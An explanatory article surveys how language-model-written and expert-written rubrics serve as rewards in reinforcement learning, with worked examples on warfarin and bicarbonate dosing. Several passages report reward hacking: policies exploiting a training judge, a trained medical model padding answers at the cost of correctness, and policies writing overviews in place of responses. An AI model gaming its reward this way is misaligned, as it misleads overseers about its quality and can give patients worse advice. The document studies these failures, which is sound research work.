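# Rubrics Written by Language Models and Rubrics Written by Experts as Rewards for Training

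## What is a prompt-specific rubric, and how does it become a reward?

A prompt-specific rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, which a grader can apply to any response to that prompt. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark essays this way. Developers of language models now use these rubrics in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones with high rewards. Doctors, lawyers or scientists can write the criteria, but another language model can do it far more cheaply. It is an open question which rubrics are better. Generated rubrics look far worse than human ones when researchers use them to judge hard pairs of responses, but they do about as well in some training experiments.

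### Tasks with no automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs many graded answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. One pass through the questions therefore requires about nine million grades, more than any team of people could supply. A short program can grade mathematics answers by comparing the final answer with the known solution, and it can grade code by running a test suite. Researchers call training on such grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

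When someone asks whether an elderly man on the blood thinner warfarin may take ibuprofen for a sore knee, good answers share no final line that a program could match. An answer can also be right about the danger but give no useful advice on what to do instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality as criteria that all matter at once in fields like medicine.

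Developers could already get around this by training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, or by asking a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. With a bare rating, nobody can see what the score is based on. A rubric replaces the broad question of how good an answer is with several narrow ones, most of which take a yes or a no. A language model still has to answer them, so a rubric is a weaker check than a test suite. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the model that does the checking.

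The same training run can use both kinds of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a language model with a rubric for research reports.

Gunjal's team also trained a model using one fixed list of criteria for every question (the answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful). It performed worse than the models trained with prompt-specific lists. They attribute the gap to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the common mistakes in answering it.

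### Policy, judge and generator

The model being trained is the *policy*. A second model, the *judge*, decides whether each response meets each criterion. If no human wrote the rubric, a third model, the *generator*, wrote it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat these as separate parts of one system and add a fourth, the rule that combines the judge's verdicts into feedback.

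The generator usually writes all the rubrics before training starts. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) build each rubric once, from the prompt alone, and reuse it for every response. Other methods add criteria during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research reports, and at each step their generator read the policy's latest answers and proposed new criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with those of a control model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues for updating rubrics because a fixed rubric becomes less informative as the policy changes.

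There is one more author to keep track of, which is whoever wrote the rubric for the final evaluation. Suppose a generator always forgets to check for drug interactions. If the same generator writes the test, a policy that ignores drug interactions will pass it, and the experiment will count as a success. Three projects filled the roles like this:

| Work | Policy | Generator | Judge during training | Final evaluation |
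|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, with physician-written rubrics |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Four benchmarks with human-written or human-verified rubrics |
| Weng and colleagues | Four open models | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Five public benchmarks of instruction following, writing and general chat |

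Gunjal's team tested on rubrics written by physicians, but the test was only partly independent of training because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes could have kept some of its advantage in the test. Mahmoud and colleagues guard against this by evaluating with a panel of three stronger models, from three different companies, that are not used in training.

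### From verdicts to a number

Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. If all weights are equal, the reward is the fraction of criteria the response satisfies. If the only criterion is that the response matches the known answer, the formula becomes the ordinary automatic check, which is why Gunjal and colleagues call verifiable rewards a special case of their rubric rewards.

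Partial credit matters because models often fail to satisfy every criterion on difficult prompts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on training with expert-written rubrics, reports that the strongest model in its comparison satisfied every criterion on only 40.4% of 75 difficult prompts, and that five models did so on fewer than 5%. For models like those five, an all-or-nothing reward would be zero on nearly every prompt and would give them little to learn from. A weighted share of the criteria met still distinguishes an answer that meets nine criteria from one that meets four. In Weng's system and in DR Tulu, the judge can also award half a point on a single criterion.

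The judge's verdict, $c_j$, may be wrong. On medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of their panel on 82.9% of criteria, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. The way the judge is questioned may also affect its verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the judge one criterion per call, so that a good impression on one point does not influence the verdict on the next. Mahmoud and colleagues ask for all the verdicts in a single call.

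Papers differ in how they score criteria that describe faults. Gunjal's team words each such criterion as avoiding the fault ("the response avoids misinformation") and gives it a positive weight. Under Mahmoud's formula, a fault can have a negative weight, a response that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight, and the total is divided by the sum of all absolute weights. In DR Tulu, a fault subtracts from the total, and the divisor includes only the positive weights. If a rubric has ten points for merits and one fault worth minus two, a blank response earns no merit points and commits no fault, so it scores 2/12, or about 0.17, under Mahmoud's formula and 0 under DR Tulu's.

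Developers can also ask the judge for a single score based on the whole rubric, instead of summing scores for each criterion. Gunjal's team calls this implicit aggregation. Their judge scores each response from 1 to 10, and they rescale the score to between 0 and 1. The judge decides how much each criterion matters in context, so nobody has to tune the weights. This method did best overall in their experiments, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Weng's team keeps the weighted sum and averages it with an overall score from a separate judge that doesn't see the rubric. They argue that judging criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together.

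### Group-relative training

Most of these projects turn rewards into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (Gunjal's team used 16), and the judge's verdicts give each a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*:

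$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token of a response somewhat more likely if the response's advantage is positive, and somewhat less likely if it is negative. The older method, PPO, needed a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation biases the optimization, and uses only the difference between each reward and the group mean. Weng's team also omits this division.

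So the absolute reward hardly matters. Training makes a response with a reward of 0.6 more likely if the other responses to the same prompt scored lower, and less likely if they scored higher.

### A worked example

Take the warfarin question again, with an invented rubric of four criteria and three invented responses.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | yes | yes | no |
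| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Suggests asking about paracetamol instead | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | no | no | yes |

The weights add up to 10. Response A earns 4 + 3 = 7 points, B earns 4 + 2 = 6, and C earns 2 + 1 = 3. If the rubric's author had not thought of the danger signs, the weights would add up to 7, and A would earn only 4 points for the same response, with the judge's other verdicts unchanged.

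| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with four criteria | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Distance from the mean (0.53) | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| Advantage, after dividing by the standard deviation | +0.98 | +0.39 | −1.37 |
| Reward without the danger signs | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Distance from the mean (0.62) | −0.05 | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Advantage, after dividing by the standard deviation | −0.27 | +1.34 | −1.07 |

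With the shorter rubric, A falls from first place to second, and its advantage changes from positive to negative. Training now makes the answer that lists the danger signs less likely, whereas the full rubric made it more likely. This happens even though no criterion penalizes listing them and the judge has made no mistake. It therefore matters who writes the rubric, because training doesn't reward what the author leaves out.

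Not every omission does this much harm. Delete the plain-language criterion instead, or the one about paracetamol, and the order stays A, B, C. One can see why by splitting a response's distance from the mean into the parts that come from each criterion. With $W$ for the total weight, $c_{ij}$ for the verdict on response $i$ and $\bar{c}_j$ for the share of the group that meets criterion $j$,

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j)$$

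A criterion that every response meets, or that none meets, contributes zero, so DR Tulu's training procedure deletes such criteria. Two rubrics can therefore look quite different and still push the policy the same way, if its responses all pass or all fail each criterion on which the rubrics differ. Rubrics that differ in only one line can also push the policy in opposite directions, as they do here.

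Mahmoud and colleagues report a real case of a policy improving on what its rubrics list and getting worse on what they leave out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with generated rubrics, using the more accurate of their two judges, and then had a panel of three models compare its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it was not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded a response for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding. This imbalance may explain the result. The team calls its evidence for that explanation correlational and ran each configuration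 only once, but the gap is too wide to attribute to judge error.

### Four degrees of expert involvement

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of writing rubrics by how much people take part, from experts alone through mixed arrangements to models alone. This is more precise than labelling each rubric "human" or "machine", but for training rewards it also helps to specify what the generator sees.

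An *expert-written* rubric consists of criteria that people qualified in the field wrote without a generator. For an *expert-seeded* rubric, the generator receives some criteria or sample rubrics that experts wrote and produces similar ones. One system in Chen's survey, for instance, retrieves existing rubrics for related questions and gives them to the generator as examples. The survey also covers the reverse order, in which a model drafts the criteria and experts correct them. For a *reference-guided* rubric, the generator receives a good answer to the prompt and turns its contents into criteria, as in most of the work by Gunjal and colleagues. For a *reference-free* rubric, the generator receives no such answer. The generator used by Weng and colleagues, for example, receives only the prompt and a rough label for the type of task.

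The distinction between reference-guided and reference-free rubrics is not sharp. A reference answer may come from an expert or from a stronger language model, and if it comes from a model, the rubric may contain no human expertise specific to that question. DR Tulu's rubrics count as reference-free because their generator has no reference answer, but it receives documents from a web search and several of the policy's own attempts. It therefore has information that the policy lacked when it answered. Shao and colleagues argue that a model writing criteria from memory alone risks missing evidence and subtle errors.

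The useful comparison is among these four kinds. A finding that generated rubrics match or fall short of human ones means little unless we know what the generator was given. A physician's answer to the same question, for example, already contains much of what a physician would put in the rubric.

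## How does a language model write a rubric from a reference answer?

A reference answer is only one good response to a prompt, but a rubric has to score any response. The language model writing the rubric therefore has to identify which parts of the reference every good answer needs and assign a weight to each.

### The procedure in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. It should be based on guidance from human experts or a high-quality substitute. It should cover several aspects of quality, such as accuracy, style and safety, and list common mistakes. It should give more weight to a correct fact than to clear wording. A judge should be able to check each item on its own, without outside sources or knowledge of the field.

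The language model receives a question and a reference answer, which takes the place of expert input, along with instructions to write between 7 and 20 rubric items. Each item has a short title, a sentence stating exactly what to look for, and a label. The label is *Essential* for critical facts and safety checks, *Important* for key reasoning, *Optional* for helpful extras, and *Pitfall* for mistakes or omissions that are common on that question. According to the instructions, the reference answer is ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive", and the model should use it only as guidance.

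The generator also gives each item a number, from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. The team's weighted-sum reward replaces these numbers with one fixed weight per label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the team's other method, the judge gives one overall rating based on the question, the response and the rubric. It doesn't see the reference, so it can't use anything in the reference that the generator left out of the rubric.

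Gunjal and colleagues applied this procedure to two collections of existing questions. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for RaR-Medicine, which has 20,166 medical questions, about half of them on diagnosis. The model o3-mini wrote the rubrics for RaR-Science, which has 20,625 physics, chemistry and biology questions covering the same topics as GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. In both collections, rubrics average about 7.5 items, just above the minimum, and about one item per rubric is a pitfall.

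### The bicarbonate question

In one published example, a 65 kg man's blood has become dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much base his blood lacks, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then explains that doctors usually begin with a partial correction, because correcting too fast is risky, and recommends about 150 mEq.

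Now take an invented response that quotes all the patient's measurements, calls the acidosis severe and in need of careful treatment, and works out the 780 mEq step by step. It then recommends giving the full 780 mEq within four hours, about five times the reference's dose. These are the rubric's seven items, shortened, with the verdicts this response would get:

| Item | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
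| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | unclear |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and bicarbonate level | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | yes |
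| Omits the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | no credit |

The weights add up to 5.3. If the judge requires an adjusted dose for the fourth item, the response earns 2.0 points and a reward of 0.38. If showing the steps is enough, it earns 2.7 points and a reward of 0.51. Under the generator's instructions, a response that misses an Essential item is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this rule. A response that misses the safe dose loses 1.0 of the 5.3 points, or 19% of the maximum reward.

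How much this matters depends on the other responses in the group. If one of the sixteen recommends about 150 mEq and explains why, it scores much higher and training favours it. If all sixteen recommend the full dose, the dosing item has no effect, and training favours whichever unsafe answers show their arithmetic best.

The table assumes that an answer which ignores the risks gets no credit for the pitfall item, in line with the positive wording that Gunjal and colleagues describe. But they also instruct the generator to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the item in this rubric begins with "Does not mention". A judge that takes it literally would answer "yes" for the unsafe response and award it 0.9 points, raising its reward to between 0.55 and 0.68. An otherwise perfect answer that warns about the risks would lose those points and drop to 0.83. The better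 answer would still score higher, but by a much smaller margin. The team's overall-rating method is probably less exposed to this problem, because its judge is shown that the item is a pitfall.

### What the rubric inherits

The reference answer includes a calculation for 780 mEq but not for the smaller dose of 150 mEq, which it justifies only by citing unnamed "safe clinical guidelines." If a language model wrote the reference, an expert may never have checked that number. The generator nevertheless made "about 150 mEq" an Essential item, so the judge only checks whether that number appears in the response. A physician who preferred to start with 100 mEq and then repeat the blood tests would lose about a fifth of the reward. When items are written so that a judge can check them without medical knowledge, nothing prompts the judge to question whether the items themselves are correct.

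When the reference is right, the same precision is an advantage. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 490 pairs of medical answers, each made up of a correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. With a single generic rubric, the results depended heavily on how capable the judge was. The gap between judges narrowed with rubrics written by a model that had seen background material on the correct answer. In those rubrics, 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. On the hardest pairs, they separated the correct answer from the false one with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the fact-checking criteria, the score fell to 0.66.

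Projects differ in how much they tell the generator to rely on the reference. *RubricHub* (2026) describes the reference as "authoritative context" in its generation prompt and requests criteria that penalize responses that fall short of its quality. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark built on patient records, instructs the generator to verify the reference's conclusions before repeating them, and to write an item about the reasoning instead of the conclusion when a claim is debatable. For the bicarbonate question, the item might require a cautious first dose and a reason for it, without specifying the amount. This seems like an improvement, though it depends on the generator correctly identifying debatable claims.

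In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) check the reference against outside evidence. They collect cases in which verified physicians answered patients online, and a model compares each piece of the physician's advice with retrieved guidelines and research. If the evidence contradicts any piece, they discard the whole case. A generator then turns the advice in the remaining cases into criteria. They built these rubrics for evaluation, but a training pipeline could use the same filter.

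### When the reference is one sentence

A rubric can also be called "reference-guided" when very little of it comes from the reference answer. In one example from RaR-Science, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The respondent must also consider the rule that like dissolves like and the role of $K_{sp}$ values (constants that describe how far salts dissolve), and give examples of how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The whole reference answer is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene."

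The generator again produced seven items with a total weight of 5.3. The reference supports only one, which checks the direction of the comparison and carries 19% of the weight. The generator wrote the others from the question and its own knowledge. Some of this knowledge is useful, such as the pitfall against treating boric acid, a covalent compound, as if $K_{sp}$ values for ionic compounds determined its solubility. This pitfall says what the answer "must not" do, so a "yes" is good, unlike a "yes" on the bicarbonate pitfall.

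But another item, labelled Important, requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers could modify solubility and to give an example. The word is presumably a garbling of "emulsifiers", which the generator copied from the question without flagging it. A response that explains immulcifiers as if they were real earns the 0.7 points, while one that only points out the mistake may not. The one-sentence reference could not have prevented this, because it does not address that part of the question.

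One item in the bicarbonate rubric also goes beyond the reference answer. The item is about using the patient's pH, PCO2 and bicarbonate level, but the reference mentions only pH, so a strict judge would mark the reference down.

### References that the model makes for itself

If a question has no reference answer, a model can try to produce one from its own attempts. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers each question eight times. A frozen copy of the original model, which is not given the question, merges the eight answers into one, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria from the merged answer. GPT-4o judges each of the eight attempts against these criteria, and the reward is the fraction met. GRPO needs several attempts per question anyway, so making the rubric adds only two calls to the model, plus the judging.

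The idea is that a model's attempts differ where it is unsure, so comparing them can expose mistakes that a single attempt would hide. Jayalath and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, where they could check the merged answers. When one small model merged eight attempts, its answers were right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for choosing the most common answer. With only one attempt to work from, merging barely helped (80% against 79%), so the gain did not come simply from answering once more. On about 1% of questions, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong.

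Health questions have no such check, and merging improved the answers only slightly. On HealthBench, merged answers from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, compared with 0.29 for single answers. Yet the same model reached 0.38 after training with rubrics made from merged answers, compared with 0.34 for rubrics made from the question alone. A reference only slightly better than the policy's own answers can apparently still improve the rubric. As training continues, the attempts become more alike and merging them helps less.

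The method has no protection against mistakes that the attempts share. In one published example, a user asks for an admission note on a 71-year-old man with a stroke, and supplies the examination, scan and laboratory findings. The generated criteria require the note to record no chest pain, no breathlessness, no fainting, no diabetes or hypertension, and no recent falls or head injury. The user said none of this, and gave the man's blood pressure as 148/90, which is high. Another criterion lists a statin among his medications, though the user mentioned only warfarin. These criteria would reward the policy for inventing parts of a patient's record. Some of the attempts probably invented these details and the merged answer kept them, since the merging prompt includes an instruction to preserve all key insights.

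### Rubrics from documents

A generator can instead work from a document that contains the answer, and write both the question and the rubric. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) does this with research papers to train a model to plan research. The generator picks out up to three new ideas from each paper. For each idea, it describes the problem as the researchers faced it, without the solution, and drafts 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model keeps the best 10 criteria for each problem, then the best problem for each paper. The policy sees only the problem. A frozen copy of the policy judges the plans using the criteria and a model-written summary of the solution, which give it an advantage over the policy even though both started as the same model.

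Unlike most such projects, this one had experts check the criteria. Specialists in machine learning rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan, which strongly supports the method. The paper's sample rubric shows what the other 16% may look like. The task in it is to design an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Half of the criteria restate requirements from the task. The rest include a trial-and-error procedure modelled on how people learn to use tools, and a rule that compares consecutive versions to decide when to stop revising. These two look like the source paper's own design choices. A plan that improved the documentation using logs of real use could meet every stated requirement and still fail both criteria.

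*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. The generator, GPT-OSS-120B, first summarizes a document's main contribution, concepts and style of reasoning. It then writes questions about the document, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A last step adds the terms and concepts that a good answer should contain. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, answers from the question alone, while the judge sees the rubric and the passage, so it can check claims against the original text.

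The policy's score on unseen questions of the same kind rose from 26.1% to 71.7% after training. The judge that gave these scores also gave the rewards in training, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have learned to exploit it. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which does not depend on that judge, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, but the starting score is about what guessing among four options would give, and the result comes from a single run. The filters on the generated data checked only structure, such as a minimum number of criteria and no negative weights, so they would not catch a criterion based on a misreading of its document.

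### Other good answers and unmentioned errors

A rubric written from a correct reference answer can penalize other correct answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Rubricon* when they tried to improve generated rubrics. One model compared responses with an expert's answer and listed the flaws it found, and another turned those flaws into new criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, so a response could lose points for solving the problem differently. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classes such criteria as "Misaligned or Rigid", a category that includes narrow requirements nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt.

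Experts in the field can remove such criteria. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, a model drafts each rubric from the original physician's reply, and physicians then revise or delete the criteria that are too specific to that reply. They treat the reply as a starting point, not as the correct answer. This editing requires some of the expert labour that generated rubrics are supposed to save, though it may take less time than writing a rubric from scratch.

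Chen and colleagues instead suggest relying more on negative criteria. They argue that when many answers are valid, the possible errors are fewer and easier to list than the merits. But a good reference answer contains no errors to copy. The generator can reverse a statement in the reference, as Yan and colleagues do when they turn a physician's advice about a viral infection into a penalty for suggesting antibiotics. Otherwise it has to predict which mistakes a model will make. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall items made no difference to their trained model's HealthBench score. They suggest that good pitfall items are hard to generate because that requires anticipating a model's most common or serious failures.

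Reversing the reference catches only errors that contradict it. A response could meet every requirement of the bicarbonate rubric, add that the patient needs no further blood tests, and still receive full marks. Farrow and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by inserting a single medical error into otherwise unchanged answers. On LiveMedBench, whose rubrics come from physicians' answers, the most common result was no change in score. The same was true of two benchmarks whose rubrics physicians had written themselves, so the problem is not specific to reference answers. The rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to urgent care. Wrong doses, wrong thresholds and unsupported additions were harder to anticipate. The bicarbonate rubric has an item on the dose because the question asked for one, but nothing on the dose of any other drug that a response might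 mention.

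## How does a language model write a rubric without a reference answer?

Most requests to a language model have no reference answer. The model writing the rubric can work from the request alone, or it can read several responses and look for what separates the good ones from the bad. The responses give it more information, but they also introduce the mistakes and habits of the models that wrote them.

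### Checklists from the instruction alone

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes TICK, a method from Cook and colleagues (2024) in which a single call to a language model turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions. A response's score is the share of questions that a judge answers with yes. If the instruction is to write a haiku about autumn, the questions might be whether the poem has three lines, whether the lines have five, seven and five syllables, and whether it is about autumn. The instruction doesn't specify what makes one haiku better than another, so the model has to supply this from general knowledge or leave it out.

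Rubrics written from the prompt alone work well enough when one response is clearly better. Zhou and Tan used TICK's method to score 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection in which each pair has a known better response. The better response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested harder pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark, in which GPT-4o wrote both responses. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone.

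Ties may explain part of that drop, since two responses by the same model often meet the same broad criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, gave half credit for ties and used newer models. In their tests, rubrics written from the prompt alone picked the better response in 54% to 71% of cases, depending on the JudgeBench subject, and were barely above chance on reasoning questions. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also concludes that checklists do not always improve an evaluation.

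### Training on checklist feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists as a training signal, in a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. It compares two ways of extracting a checklist. The direct way is the same as TICK's. In the candidate-based way, four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, so that the answers vary in quality. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists all the ways a response could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

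When the researchers rated checklists for 50 instructions by hand, the candidate-based ones scored higher for comprehensiveness (82 against 74) and much higher for testing one thing per item (90 against 68). GPT-4o rated checklists for 500 instructions and also preferred the candidate-based ones overall, but it rated them slightly less comprehensive (65 against 69). Flawed answers therefore seem to help a generator write more focused items, but it is unclear whether they make the checklist more comprehensive. The method may not be entirely reference-free, since Zhou and Tan list it among those that take a reference response and add a variant that doesn't.

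In early experiments, policies learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The team then added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, to check whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

To create training data, the policy answers each instruction twice. The judge, also Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the team averages the scores. If code can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, a model also writes a small program to check it. The team averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score, so each can offset errors in the other. For example, one response to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish was a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100, but the judge gave it 0. Without a checklist, the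 same judge had given the jumble 100, the same score it gave a correct translation.

A response's overall score is the weighted average of its item scores. The team keeps the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one item, and labels the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected". For instance, two good sentences containing the word "dense" scored 97.3 and 96.6, so the filter would probably discard that pair.

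Viswanathan and colleagues train on these preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Once a pair has passed the filter, the size of the gap between the two scores does not matter, so the checklist, unlike a GRPO reward, only has to put the two responses in the right order. They leave algorithms like GRPO to future work.

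The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored before and after training with different signals. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its general answers with those of another model.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
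| Same judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Direct checklists | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| Candidate-based checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same judge model, which also gives 25 scores. The judge's scores made the policy slightly worse on every benchmark when it had no checklist, but improved the policy on all five when it used candidate-based checklists. The advantage of these checklists over direct ones comes mainly from FollowBench, since the two kinds tied on InFoBench, and Viswanathan and colleagues attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise.

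On RewardBench, Skywork picked the better response considerably more often than the checklists did (90% against 81% on the hard chat pairs), but training with the checklists produced the better policy on three of the five benchmarks. Accuracy on response pairs was a poor predictor of how well these signals worked in training.

### What separates a better response from a worse one

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a preferred and a rejected response, labelled as such, and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. These include *hard rules* stated in the prompt and implicit *principles*, such as sound reasoning. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the pair, and the team keeps the rubric only if the model picks the preferred response.

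That filter is weak because the generator was told which response had won before it wrote the rubric. If the preferred response happened to cite three studies, a criterion requiring three studies would pass the filter. The labels for science and medical questions came from two reward models' rankings, not from people.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on the surviving rubrics, so that it can write new ones from a prompt alone. They also fine-tune a judge to use these rubrics. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% on tests with response pairs, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without fine-tuning. Some of this gain may come from fine-tuning the judge.

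*QUBRIC* (2026) compares a response from a stronger "teacher" model with one from the policy. Its instructions also turn content that both responses share into criteria, assuming it is probably essential, though it could be a shared mistake. Each criterion must include all the details that the judge needs, so facts from the teacher's response go into the rubric, and that response serves much like a reference answer.

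Most of these methods contrast good responses with bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue for comparing two very good ones. Their reason is mathematical. If training maximizes a reward $r$ while keeping the policy close to the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose that the starting model's responses have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the tenth of responses with the highest rewards makes up about 63% of what the policy writes, and the lowest tenth makes up less than 0.01%. Ranking mistakes among poor responses therefore hardly matter, but mistakes at the top determine what the policy learns to write.

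In one procedure, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. Researchers use it to score a pool of responses from strong models and select the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies what distinguishes these two and uses it to add a criterion or sharpen an existing one, and the process repeats. In one example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms were tied. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion that the response must mention the urgent imaging needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

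Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with several versions of these rubrics, using GRPO, and tested the results on HealthBench:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.316 |
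| Refined with four pairs from a varied set of strong models | 0.351 |

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so the improvement is more than GPT-4.1 agreeing with itself. The two middle rows support the argument best because they differ only in response quality. The last row also reflects more rounds of refinement.

### Splitting broad criteria

Shen and colleagues call their method recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). The generator reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first rubric. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the generator splits it because it is too broad to tell the responses apart. For example, "Explains the risks of the drug" might become one criterion about bleeding and another about stomach ulcers.

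Two filters then remove criteria that repeat others and criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over responses from GPT-4o. The loop ends after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

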